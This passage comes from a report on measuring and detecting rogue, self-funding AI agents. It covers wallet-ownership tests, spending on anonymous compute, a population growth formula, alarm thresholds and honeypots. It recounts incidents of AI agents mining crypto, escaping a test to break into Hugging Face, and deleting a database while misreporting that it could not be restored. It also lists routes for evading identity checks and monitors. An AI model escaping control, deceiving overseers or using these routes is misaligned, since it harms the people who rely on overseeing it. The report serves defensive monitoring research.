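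Some owners never withdraw anything. If one in ten never does, the ownerless share can't rise above about 9%, however long the observer waits. Most of the wallets would belong to people who run private bots and leave the profit there. An observer therefore needs other evidence, such as a certificate or information about the owner, before treating a wallet as ownerless.

### Wallets with many owners, or a false one

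A *custodial platform* is a company that holds the keys to its customers' wallets. If it pools the money of 1,000 customers in one wallet, an observer sees a single large earner. If it gives each customer's agent a separate wallet but funds them all from one treasury, step 2 will group those wallets under one operator. Ling and colleagues warn that a legitimate custodial platform and a pool of wallets built to manufacture payments can both have this structure.

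The platform can move the funds, so its wallets don't belong in a measure of ownerless income. But one of its customers could be a rogue agent with a false identity, and an outsider couldn't tell. If an agent sends $500 to the platform's pooled address, an outsider also can't tell whether the money went to the agent's owner, a supplier or the agent's own account.

A rogue agent could also get a person to act as its owner. Qu and colleagues point to RentAHuman, a service that agents already use to hire people for tasks in the physical world. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that buys identity credentials on the grey market and hires people to pass biometric checks, until official records show a verified human owner who doesn't exist. Step 3 of the procedure above would exclude this agent's wallet.

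An observer might catch such arrangements by checking what the supposed owner does with the money. If the owner receives $1,000 a month and quickly spends $900 on computing power for the same agent, they may be a go-between who keeps a 10% fee. But a small business owner who reinvests their profit would leave a similar record. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask the supposed owner whether they or the agent makes the decisions, and whether they can switch the agent off.

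### Agents that people launch for profit

An agent can be rogue even when a real person profits from it. In the fictional scenario *Rogue Replication Timeline*, 70% of rogue agents focus on making money, and most of these send their earnings to anonymous accounts belonging to the people or companies that launched them. They count as rogue in the scenario because they are beyond anyone's control, even though many still follow their original instructions.

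In the scenario, about 70,000 of the 100,000 rogue agents would focus on making money. If 60% of those (42,000) paid a surplus to the people who launched them, only the other 28,000 would have ownerless wallets. If all 70,000 earned the same amount, a strict measure of ownerless income would capture at most 40% of their total income.

The scenario's proportions are invented, but the incentive behind them is real, so an observer should also report a broader figure that includes wallets whose payouts go to unidentified people. This figure would capture far more of the agents that people launch for profit, but its leak rate would be much higher because it would also include every private bot whose owner withdraws money anonymously.

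Investigators can follow the payouts. A fully independent agent may never send money to a person, but someone who launches an agent for profit will probably want to spend the proceeds, and may have to use an exchange that checks identities. If investigators find this person, they should check whether the person can still stop the agent. If not, the agent's income belongs in the broader figure, even though investigators know who profits from it.

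### Estimating the error rates with known wallets

When an observer estimates the procedure's leak rate by testing it on wallets with known owners, the analysts should not know which wallets those are. The leak rate is the share of this group's income that goes to wallets that pass as ownerless. If 12 out of 400 wallets pass and they earn 10% of the group's income, the leak rate is 10%, even though they are only 3% of the wallets.

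Showing that a leak rate is very low takes a large sample. The earlier filter example assumed a leak rate of 0.5%. Even if none of 600 wallets with known owners passed as ownerless, the observer could only be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of similar wallets would pass.

People who volunteer their wallets for such a test are probably easier to identify than the average bot owner. A better sample would include wallets whose owners became known later, for example through a court case. The analysts would see only the payments made before the owner became known.

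Researchers could estimate the capture rate without any confirmed rogue wallets by creating ownerless ones, giving test agents sealed keys and small budgets for lawful work. The researchers could keep a switch to stop the machines but have no access to the money, much as TEE_HEE's developers did. If 14 of 20 test agents were classified as ownerless, the estimate would be 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 48% to 85%.

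The analysts should not see the test agents' certificates, since a rogue agent probably wouldn't publish one. Even then, the estimate would probably be too high. The test agents would have no reason to hide, whereas a rogue agent could pay a person to pose as its owner or mix its money with customers' money on a custodial platform. Some test agents should try these methods, with paid volunteers and the platform's consent, so that researchers can measure how far the capture rate falls.

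## Measure spending on compute sold without identity checks

Income shows whether a rogue agent can afford to keep running, but not whether it will add more agents. A self-funding rogue population grows only if its agents spend part of their surplus on running more agents, so their spending can be a warning sign of growth. The spending most worth watching is on *anonymous compute*, meaning computing power or model access that buyers can get without proving who they are, because a rogue agent has no legal identity of its own to show.

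### How surplus becomes growth

The *reinvestment share* is the part of an agent's surplus that it spends on running more agents. Let $s$ be this share, $y$ an agent's monthly income, $c$ its monthly running costs, $k$ the cost of starting a new agent, and $d$ the share of agents that someone shuts down each month. The population's monthly growth rate is then

$$g = \frac{s\,(y - c)}{k} - d$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that each agent earns $900 a month and costs $600 to run, a new agent costs $400 to start, and hosts shut down 35% of the agents each month. If each agent spends 80% of its $300 surplus, or $240, on starting new agents, it pays for 0.6 of a new agent, and the population grows by 25% a month (60% minus 35%). If it spends 10% that way and sends the rest to an owner, it pays for 0.075 of a new agent, and the population shrinks by 27.5% a month.

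| Starting with 100 agents | 80% reinvested | 10% reinvested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per agent | $900 | $900 |
| Total income in the first month | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Running costs | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Spending on new agents | $24,000 | $3,000 |
| Agents after one month | 125 | 72.5 |
| Agents after six months | 381 | 15 |

Income per agent is the same in the growing and shrinking populations throughout. Total income diverges later, but only because the populations have already changed in size. Spending differs from the start. If all the costs go to sellers of computing power and model access, the growing population spends $84,000 in the first month and the shrinking one spends $63,000.

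The formula is a version of Qu and colleagues' condition that agents must copy themselves faster than others take them down. The first term is the rate at which each agent adds copies, and $d$ is the takedown rate. In the example, replacing the 35 agents lost each month costs $14,000, or 47% of the combined surplus. If the agents reinvest a smaller share, the population shrinks even though every agent makes a profit.

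Covering costs is therefore not enough for growth, because an agent that earns exactly what its graphics processor (GPU) costs has no money left to rent a second one. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues instead that if a GPU rented for $1 an hour and an AI could earn $1 an hour continuously, the result would be "something like an exponential process". Segerie also expects the number of AIs to level off at some point. The formula leaves that out because it keeps income and the shutdown rate fixed, whereas in practice more agents would compete for the same jobs and be easier to find.

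The formula also assumes that the agents pool their money. An agent with its own wallet would need about seven weeks to save $400 at $240 a month. If agents lost their savings when a host shut them down, only about 49 of every 100 would last long enough to buy a copy. Those 49 and their copies would make 98 agents, so the population would shrink slightly instead of growing by 25% a month. Rogue agents therefore have a reason to pool their money, which would make their wallets easier to group.

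Low spending is not very reassuring if agents have large savings. The original Spore.fun agent's wallet holds $114,072, enough to pay for 285 new agents at once at $400 each.

Lower running costs can also make a population of agents grow faster while each agent spends less. If running costs in the example fell from $600 to $300 a month, an agent that reinvested 80% of its surplus would spend $780 a month instead of $840, but the population would grow by 85% a month instead of 25%. An observer should therefore convert dollars into machine-hours or amounts of model use wherever prices are known.

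### Where agents can buy computing power

An agent needs either a machine powerful enough to run a model, or an ordinary server and paid access to someone else's model. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as sellers of model access that accept cryptocurrency. Sellers that accept cryptocurrency can still ask for identity documents, but some newer ones advertise that they don't.

Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes Conway Cloud, which sells Linux servers and model access for stablecoins with "no account, no KYC, no human registration required". KYC ("know your customer") is the identity check that banks carry out. The project also publishes a template for an agent called the Automaton, which regularly checks its wallet balance, cuts back when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. Sigil, the project's creator, calls the Automaton self-replicating.

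When Bankless wrote about Conway Cloud in February 2026, nobody had verified that it worked at meaningful scale. Sigil reports buying more servers for it, but those purchases don't show how many of its customers are agents.

prim.sh rents out servers by the second. Customers can pay through Stripe, on Base or over Lightning, a network for fast Bitcoin payments. The payment receipt serves as the customer's identity and as proof that they own the server. Prices run from $0.007 an hour for a tiny server to $1.10 for one with a GPU, or from about $5 to $800 a month.

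An agent that rents a machine through a reseller can bypass the cloud company's identity checks. *x402 Compute*, a listing on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for OpenClaw agents, offers machines from the cloud companies Vultr and DigitalOcean for USDC on Base or Solana. Vultr's customer is presumably the reseller, so even a strict check on that customer wouldn't identify the agent using the machine. The listing also offers "confidential" access to models running in secure hardware, which is meant to keep customers' requests private but may also leave the seller with less to report.

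Some compute is free. E2B's *Pricing* lists $100 of credit that doesn't require a credit card. A customer can use it to run up to 20 temporary machines at once, for up to an hour each. AMD (2026) gives members of its developer programme $100 of credit and explains how to use it to run OpenClaw with an open model on one of its data-centre chips. An agent that could keep opening such accounts would have compute without making a purchase.

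These are the sellers' own descriptions of their requirements. They don't establish what the law in each seller's country requires, and a seller can add an identity check at any time. Sellers' descriptions of their rivals are even less reliable. prim.sh claims that every other cloud provider requires a credit card, but E2B's free tier doesn't. An observer should record each seller's terms with a date and confirm them through small test purchases.

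The observer has to measure spending on model access as well as servers. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens (pieces of words) a day, which would cost about $75. The smallest prim.sh server costs 17 cents a day. If an agent had only those two expenses, a measure of anonymous server rental would miss more than 99% of its spending.

### What the blockchain shows and what only sellers know

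| Question | What an observer of the blockchain sees | What the seller sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid? | The paying address | The paying address, and any email or network address the buyer used |
| What did they buy? | Usually just the amount | The type of machine or model, and how much the buyer used it |
| When did they use it? | The time of the payment, which can be weeks earlier | When each machine started and stopped |
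| Is this a new agent? | A hint, if one buyer funds a new wallet that then buys computing power | A new machine, perhaps one started from a copy of another machine's disk |
| Why did it stop? | Only that the payments ended | Whether the money ran out, the customer deleted the machine or the seller shut it down |
| Did anyone pay by card? | Nothing | The payment |

An observer with access only to the blockchain could build the measure like this:

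1. Buy the cheapest product from each anonymous seller and note which address receives the money.
2. Add up all payments to those addresses, including ordinary transfers, and remove the sellers' payments to themselves.
3. Group the paying wallets by operator, and compare what each group spends on computing power with what it earns from outsiders.
4. Count the new wallets that an existing buyer funds and that soon start buying computing power themselves.

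Step 3 gives a rough estimate of the reinvestment share, but a small error in running costs can distort it badly. In the example with 80% reinvestment, each agent spends $840 a month. If the observer thinks an agent costs $650 to run instead of the actual $600, only $190 seems to be left for new agents. The estimated growth rate is then 12.5% a month, half the true figure.

Step 4 avoids this problem because it counts copies instead of inferring their number from spending. But a customer may open a new wallet for many reasons, and a copy may use its parent's wallet. Prepaid credit also makes it harder to tell when the compute was used. If an agent buys $500 of credit in January and uses it until April, the blockchain shows one large purchase and then none for months.

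Sellers can measure growth much more directly, without knowing anyone's income or running costs. If a seller starts the month with 100 suspicious machines, and 60 new ones appear and 35 stop, it ends the month with 125. The seller could publish these three counts each month for unverified customers whose machines run around the clock, without naming any of them.

One seller's counts can mislead, because an agent that moves to a competitor looks like one that has stopped. A combined count avoids this error only if both sellers report. An agent like the Automaton, which cuts back when its balance is low, could also seem to disappear from spending data while still running.

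*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a market in which GPU owners would register their machines on a blockchain, listing prices and performance, and agents would bid for them from their own wallets. If agents used it, anyone could see what they bought as well as what they paid. A rogue agent that wanted to stay hidden would have little reason to use this market while prim.sh accepts payments over Lightning, which keeps most individual payments off the public ledger.

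### Companies that run models

The companies that run frontier models can see agents that never appear in purchase data. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a cybersecurity director who said that a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few organisations can run one, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its requests to one of a small number of providers, whether it pays with stablecoins, uses a stolen card or has someone else's access key.

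A network operator can see that a machine keeps connecting to a model provider, but not the contents of its requests. The provider can see how much each account uses and, if it logs them, the requests themselves. Some providers let business customers turn off logging of prompts and outputs. If an agent buys through an intermediary, the provider may see only the intermediary's account.

Rogue agents are hard to tell apart from the many legitimate programs that use the same models. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that heavy use alone is not a reliable sign, because so many developers now generate it. A security engineer they interviewed described years of trying to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically and concluded, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but nobody has a confirmed set of rogue agents on which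 to base one.

Another interviewee suggested watching for a change in how an agent uses its tools. For example, a coding agent that stops saving finished work but keeps running code around the clock may have switched to a different job. This change would appear in the logs of the company that runs the agent, and perhaps in the model provider's, but not on a blockchain.

Model providers would see little of an agent that runs an open model on its own machine. One interviewee dismissed models that run on consumer hardware as "really not that smart". Watching model providers is therefore most useful for detecting agents that need a frontier model to earn income, and it will become less useful as smaller models become good enough to do the same work.

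Bollinger and colleagues also warn that a rogue agent might not buy computing power through legitimate channels, because it could break into machines or disguise its use of machines it already has. One interviewee cautioned that analysts tend to overestimate how much they can learn about a particular agent from blockchain records.

### Honest buyers who want privacy

Most customers of an anonymous seller may be people with ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. A journalist might rent a server to receive documents from a source, and a company might not want competitors to know what it is building. Others have no credit card that foreign sellers accept, or dislike filling in forms.

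Their purchases can hide a rogue population just as legitimate income does. Suppose anonymous sellers take in $2 million a month, including $84,000 from the 100 growing agents in the example. When those agents increase their spending by 25%, total sales rise by $21,000, or about 1%. Nobody would notice that increase in a new market where sales may change by 20% from month to month.

The source of the money helps separate the two groups. The journalist probably pays from savings, and customers don't send money to the same wallet. A self-funding agent pays for computing power with money received from outsiders. An observer can therefore restrict the measure to groups of wallets that earn or take money from outsiders and spend much of it on computing power.

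That still leaves people's own profitable bots and sanctioned agents that buy computing power for their owners. The ownership tests from the previous section can remove some of them. But the number of such customers could grow quickly, because Conway's selling point is that an agent should pay the bill instead of its owner. A developer who accepts that offer creates a wallet that receives income and pays for anonymous servers with the developer's approval.

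Observers should ask sellers for counts first, and for details of a particular customer only when other evidence points to that customer. If sellers that don't check identity start handing over customer records routinely, journalists will leave for sellers that don't report at all, and so will any rogue agent that reads the terms.

### Stolen and misused machines

A population that takes over machines without paying for them can grow while its spending stays at zero. To include these machines, the growth formula needs another term, $a$, for the number of machines that each agent takes over in a month:

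$$g = \frac{s\,(y - c)}{k} + a - d$$

Suppose the agents in the example still add 60 copies per 100 agents each month, but buy machines for only 30 of those copies and break into machines for the rest. The population still grows by 25% a month. An observer who knew the shutdown rate but counted only purchases would subtract 35% from 30% and conclude that the population was shrinking by 5% a month.

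An incident at the Chinese technology company Alibaba is often cited as an example of an AI agent taking computing power for itself. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to Alibaba, describes the training of an agent model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing calculations.

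The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring, at times that matched when the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the alerts. In one case it opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. It also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the team, the agent hadn't been prompted to do any of this and didn't need to for its tasks.

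People disagree about why the mining happened. An online post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, claimed that the model had decided money would help it complete its task. Commenters objected that the paper doesn't say this. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools during training, which could mean either a deliberate step towards a goal or a by-product. Sceptics also suggested that an employee or an outside hacker might have been responsible.

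It isn't clear that ROME did it. The incident appears in the part of the paper about preparing training data, so one commenter suspected another model, whose work the team was collecting to train ROME. According to a later statement attributed to Alibaba, a model assigned to investigate unusually high processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". When Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported on the paper in March 2026, neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions.

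If the later statement is accurate, the incident is poor evidence that agents seek money on their own. The paper mentions no wallet and no amount earned, and the agent was not rogue in the sense used here, because the team could stop it. The incident is better evidence about detection. Whatever the motive, the agent used expensive GPUs without buying anything, the team paid for them, and a firewall flagged the activity.

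The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clearer case of a model reaching other people's machines. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unreleased OpenAI model was taking a security test with some of its safeguards turned off. It escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI seems to have discovered only several days later that its model was involved. The model was apparently not looking for computing power, but an agent with the same skills could presumably look for machines to run on.

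Stolen machines leave evidence in other places. A company may notice a cloud bill it can't explain, or traffic from its servers to a model provider it doesn't use. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected a rogue agent to repair the security hole it came in through, to keep other attackers out, so a machine that someone has broken into and then patched would be worth investigating.

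If a wallet that seems to belong to an agent has a steady income but never pays for compute, the agent may be running on stolen machines. Regular payouts from a cryptocurrency mining pool would strengthen that suspicion. But a person who mines at home and pays the electricity bill from a bank account would leave the same record, as would an agent whose owner pays for its server by card.

### Can sellers keep rogue agents out?

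It should be easier to stop a rogue agent from buying computing power than to stop the fraud or theft that might pay for it, because a fraudster can operate from anywhere, while a seller of computing power needs premises, electricity and expensive chips. A growing population of rogue agents also has to make more purchases, which gives sellers more chances to notice it.

But an identity rule for large cloud companies would leave agents many other ways to get compute. An agent could hire people to buy gaming GPUs in shops, set up a company to rent servers, or use a small hosting firm in a country with lax rules. Automated obstacles may not stop agents for long either. Qu and colleagues suggest CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, as one way to keep agents out of sensitive services, but Segerie pointed out in 2024 that AI models could already solve them. Segerie also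 argues that restarting every cloud provider's machines wouldn't remove a self-copying agent, because somebody could download the model and launch it again.

Some sellers want agents as customers. Conway, for example, built its service for agents that pay their own way, so it is unlikely to add identity checks voluntarily. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticised the project, arguing that agents with little human oversight take AI in the wrong direction. Its defenders replied that cryptocurrency has always advanced through strange experiments.

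Qu and colleagues conclude that central control would affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. That is probably right, and the growth formula shows why control could still be worth having. In the example with 80% reinvestment, the population stops growing if any one of these things happens:

- The cost of starting a new agent rises from $400 to about $690, for instance because the agent has to pay a person to open each account.
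- Running costs rise from $600 to $725 a month, because anonymous sellers charge 21% more than they did.
- Sellers shut down 60% of agents a month instead of 35%.

None of these requires closing every route, but they all depend on the agents' income. If each agent earned $1,200 a month instead of $900, growth would stop only when starting a new agent cost about $1,370. Identity checks would therefore work best against agents that barely cover their costs and less well against the most capable ones.

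Tighter checks would also make the spending measure harder to interpret. If anonymous sellers begin asking for documents and their sales then fall by half, rogue agents may have stopped running, or they may have started paying people to rent servers in their own names. In the second case, money that used to go straight to sellers would go to individuals first. An observer should therefore follow the old customers' wallets for several months after a rule change to see whether the wallets' income falls too.

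## Combine the measures, set alarm levels and test them

Each measure described so far fails in a different way. To turn them into a warning someone can act on, an observer has to decide which to combine, how far they must rise before anyone responds, and how to test the alarm.

| Measure | Data needed | Likely error | What a rise would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total agent income | Public payment records | Honest and manufactured payments swamp rogue income | Agents, scripts or operators are moving more money |
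| Income without an identified owner | The total, plus ownership records from card networks and wallet companies | Errors in two large figures can exceed the small difference between them | More sellers lack a known owner, though most are probably honest |
| Income of ownerless wallets | Payment histories, payout tracing and any certificates for sealed keys | Owners who never withdraw look absent, and a hired stand-in looks like an owner | More money may be staying with agents |
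| Spending on anonymous compute | Sellers' payment addresses, ideally with their machine counts | It includes honest private customers and misses stolen machines | More unidentified customers are running machines or models |
| Joined measure: ownerless income and anonymous compute in one wallet group | Payment histories and sellers' addresses for the same wallets | Few groups qualify, so one mistake can change the result | Agents that keep their income may be spending it on staying online or adding copies |

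The joined measure is the best candidate for an alarm, because most innocent explanations account for either the ownerless income or the compute spending, but not both. Someone who leaves a trading bot's profit untouched for years may well rent its server by card, and a company that rents servers anonymously usually pays its profit to somebody. But the joined measure doesn't count an agent that earns in one wallet and pays for its server from another with no visible link between them, so an observer should also keep reporting ownerless income and compute spending separately.

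### How much a second sign adds

Suppose that rogue agents run one wallet group in every 1,000, and that rogue groups look ownerless in the ownership tests 100 times as often as other groups. If a group looks ownerless, the chance that it is rogue rises from 0.1% to about 9%. If it also spends most of its income on anonymous compute, and rogue groups do this 10 times as often as other groups, the chance rises to 50%.

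The calculation multiplies odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. One in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999, so

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 100 \times 10 = \frac{1000}{999}$$

which is almost exactly even.

Multiplying by the full 10 is correct only if the two signs are independent, and they probably aren't. Honest groups that look ownerless will mostly belong to people who value privacy, and those people also like to rent servers without showing identification. If, among groups that look ownerless, rogue ones are only twice as likely as honest ones to buy anonymous compute, then buying it raises the chance that a group is rogue from 9% to about 17%, instead of to 50%.

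The same example in numbers of groups, with invented rates, looks like this:

| Out of 100,000 wallet groups | Rogue | Not rogue | Chance that one of them is rogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All groups | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Pass the ownership tests | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Also buy anonymous compute, if the signs are independent | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Also buy anonymous compute, if the signs overlap | 30 | 150 | 17% |

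The last two rows differ only in the share of honest groups that buy anonymous compute. The share is 6% among all honest groups, but if the signs overlap, it is 30% among the 500 that look ownerless. An observer who applied the 6% figure to those 500 would be three times too confident. The right test is to count how many wallets buy anonymous compute among those that look ownerless but have known owners.

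A 17% chance is enough to justify looking more closely at a group, but not enough to shut it down, since five out of six such groups would be honest. The 17% depends on assuming that one group in 1,000 is rogue, and nobody knows the true rate. If only one group in 100,000 were rogue, the same two overlapping signs would raise the chance to 0.2%.

Counting the flagged groups doesn't show whether any of them are rogue either. In the overlapping case, the observer would flag 180 groups, compared with 150 if there were no rogue groups. But honest groups alone would account for all 180 if the rule wrongly flagged 0.18% of them instead of 0.15%. It is better to investigate a random sample of the flagged groups. In a sample of 60, about ten should turn out to be rogue.

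### Where to set the alarm

An alarm can respond to the amount of flagged income, its growth or its share of all agent income. Suppose total agent income is $5 million a month and the combined measure wrongly flags 0.15% of honest income. A normal month's reading is then about $7,500. If it usually varies by about $2,500, an alarm at $15,000 is three typical variations above normal.

A dollar amount is useful because it can be converted into a number of agents. For example, a reading of $15,000 is $7,500 above normal. If the joined measure captures 30% of rogue income, that excess implies actual rogue income of about $25,000, enough to run 34 agents for a month at a dollar an hour each.

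The alarm level has to rise as honest commerce grows. If total agent income doubled to $10 million, honest income alone would bring the normal reading to $15,000. Estimating the normal reading by averaging recent ones would let slow rogue growth go unnoticed, because the average would rise with it. It is safer to multiply total agent income by the leak rate from tests on known wallets, and to repeat those tests regularly.

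An alarm based on growth can catch a rise in income before it reaches the fixed alarm level. Suppose the readings are $8,000, $9,000, $10,500 and $12,500 while total agent income stays flat. None reaches $15,000, but four independent readings would be in rising order by chance only once in 24 times. Percentage growth is less useful when the starting amount is tiny. If income in the joined measure at one compute seller rises from $500 to $2,000, it has quadrupled but would still support fewer than three agents.

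Waiting for a second high month before raising an alarm prevents many false alarms. If each month has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the level by chance alone, and the months are independent, the chance that two consecutive months both cross it is 1 in 400. Waiting also delays the alarm by a month, during which a population that doubles every three months grows by 26%.

Rogue agents' share of total agent income is the most misleading basis for an alarm. If rogue income is $50,000 a month and legitimate income is $5 million, the rogue share is 1%. If rogue income then quadruples to $200,000 while legitimate income grows tenfold to $50 million, the share falls to 0.4%. An alarm set at 2% would not go off, and anyone watching the share would think the problem had more than halved. If legitimate income instead fell from $5 million to $2 million in a slump and rogue income stayed at $50,000, the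 share would rise to 2.4% and set off the alarm.

Share is still useful as a cross-check. When honest commerce grows and the leak rate stays the same, the joined measure should grow at the same pace as the total. If it grows faster, either the leak rate or rogue income has risen. A falling share is not a reason to be less vigilant.

The example could lead to three alarm levels:

| Level | Trigger | Response |
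| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | The joined measure exceeds $15,000 in one month, or rises for four months while the total is flat | Check for labelling errors, new products and a single operator behind the rise |
| Investigate | It exceeds $15,000 for two months and is growing faster than total agent income | Ask compute sellers for machine counts and trace a random sample of flagged groups |
| Act | Investigators confirm that at least one group's agents are running and that no person or organisation can stop them | Sellers suspend the group's machines and warn other sellers, model providers and the authorities |

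The top alarm level requires a confirmed case rather than a larger sum of money. Confirming a case takes longer, but investigators can't tell from a sum whose machines to switch off. They also need to agree on the response in advance, because a population of rogue agents that learns of the investigation could move.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a faster system for closed marketplaces in which AI agents trade. Automatic "circuit breakers" would respond to signs such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group taking an unusual amount of computing power. The mildest would raise fees or slow access for particular agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity until someone had explained the anomaly. An open blockchain has no operator who could impose such a pause, but individual compute sellers could still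 limit a suspicious customer to its current number of machines while they investigate. This would harm an honest customer much less than a shutdown would.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

In February 2026, the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published a general scale for warnings about AI systems that escape control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches. The method separates an *indicator*, which is something to watch for, from an *indication*, which is evidence that it is happening. Rising income in ownerless wallets is an indicator, and a confirmed rogue group would be an indication.

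Their list has seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition. In shortened form, the levels are:

| Level | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
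| 3, high | A consistent pattern across several real incidents, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

The scale contains no amounts, rates or numbers of incidents, so two people with the same evidence could choose different levels. For example, one confirmed rogue group might count as an isolated incident, which is level 2. But if its agents had acquired money without authorisation, copied themselves to avoid shutdown and hired a false owner, the group would show at least three indicators, which is part of level 4's description.

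IST's own examples have this problem. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, but also describe it as isolated and quickly contained. One contained incident therefore meets most of the description of level 4, except that level 4 requires incidents to be widespread. As with wallet signs, three labels for the same event are not three independent pieces of evidence. A better rule would count separate incidents, or separate sources of evidence for the same incident.

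The scale is more useful for telling officials how serious a finding is than for deciding when to start looking. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. They take no position on the current level. An income alarm could give officials earlier notice, because it can prompt an investigation before anyone has confirmed an incident.

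### Testing the alarm before relying on it

The combined measure needs the same tests as the ownership rules, on wallets with known owners and on planted agents, but with larger samples. An observer would have to run it on about 2,000 honest groups, with none flagged, to be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.15% of such groups.

Part of the test should use agents unlike those the analysts studied when they wrote the rule. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise which AI model was behind a cyberattack, then tested it on attacks that used different software around the model, or different tasks, from those in the training data. Analysts could likewise develop a rule for wallets using one team's planted agents and test it on another team's.

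Planted agents can also test the whole response. With permission from the compute sellers and any platforms involved, researchers could run a small fleet that does lawful work on a fixed budget, and increase it from 10 agents to 40 over six months. The analysts would know that a drill might happen, but not when. The researchers would measure how long the analysts took to notice the fleet, how long sellers took to answer the analysts, and whether anyone wrongly cleared the fleet. They would need a reliable way to stop every agent, and would have to subtract the fleet's income from any published figures.

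A cheaper test is to run the rule on past payments. The observer fixes the rule, applies it month by month and records when the alarm would have gone off. The observer must use only information that was available at the time, or the rule will look better than it would have been. For example, a wallet that received a company label in June has to remain unlabelled when the rule is tested on payments from March.

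Past x402 payments are useful for testing alarm rules. A good rule would not have triggered an alarm during the self-payments of November 2025 or the rush to create the joke cryptocurrency PING. The payment history contains no known group of rogue agents, so these tests can reveal false alarms but not missed rogue agents.

Researchers can partly fix this by adding simulated rogue income to the real payments. Suppose they add a fleet that starts with 10 agents earning $7,300 a month in total and doubles every three months. With the figures above, the $15,000 alarm would go off after about five months if the joined measure captured 30% of the fleet's income, and after about ten months if it captured only 10%. This shows how long a given error would delay the alarm, but the simulation depends on the researchers' assumptions about how rogue agents would behave.

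### Decoys as a check that doesn't depend on money

All the wallet measures depend on grouping wallets correctly, so a grouping error can affect every measure. Decoys, or honeypots, can provide a different kind of evidence. These are services set up to attract intruders or suspicious customers and record what they do.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put deliberately weak servers on the internet for Palisade Research. The servers' messages contained instructions aimed at language models, such as a request to enter a certain command. An ordinary attack script would ignore the request, and a person who followed it would need time to read and type, so a quick and correct response suggested an AI agent. In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, eight of them from possible agents.

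This is one of the few real figures for how uncommon agents were among attackers, although it dates from January 2025 and is certainly too low for late 2026. Something so rare is hard to search for, because a detector that wrongly flagged only one attempt in 10,000 would have produced about 800 false alarms alongside those eight. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, later showed more than 16.6 million interactions.

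Even the eight cases were uncertain. Reworr and Volkov based their time limit on agents they had built, which typically answered within 1.7 seconds. In one of the eight cases, the intruder followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. An agent that reasons for longer before each step could also exceed the limit and be mistaken for a person.

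Newer decoys collect better evidence. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that require a visitor to do something revealing, such as explaining a change in writing before it receives a password. About 90% of the time, they could tell from the answers which of 15 AI models was behind an attack. Even when they told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing helped identify the model.

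Knowing which model an agent runs could help to link incidents. If decoys in several countries began to meet agents with the same unusual combination of model and software in the same month as the combined measure rose, the findings would support each other. But knowing the model doesn't show whether anyone controls the agent, since a criminal's agent and a rogue one may run the same model.

Decoys can also detect agents that don't pay for anything. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a security company's decoy network, which recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts on AI systems. Some attackers were running their own agents on other people's exposed AI services without the owners' knowledge.

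An honest agent can connect to a decoy too. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that someone added a decoy AI model service to a system offering "free" model access. A genuine coding agent then sent the decoy a working session, including files and its history. The agent's user was probably looking for a cheaper model.

The forum post *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* suggests putting out decoys while there are few rogue agents, to learn what normal traffic looks like. The decoys would range from obvious to very well hidden, so activity at the hidden ones would suggest more capable agents. One proposed decoy is a fake data centre that asks for no identification. The post recommends decoys that are nearly useless to people and businesses, but this one would attract the same journalists and private developers as any anonymous compute seller. Its operator would, however, see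 both the wallet that paid and what the customer did with the machine.

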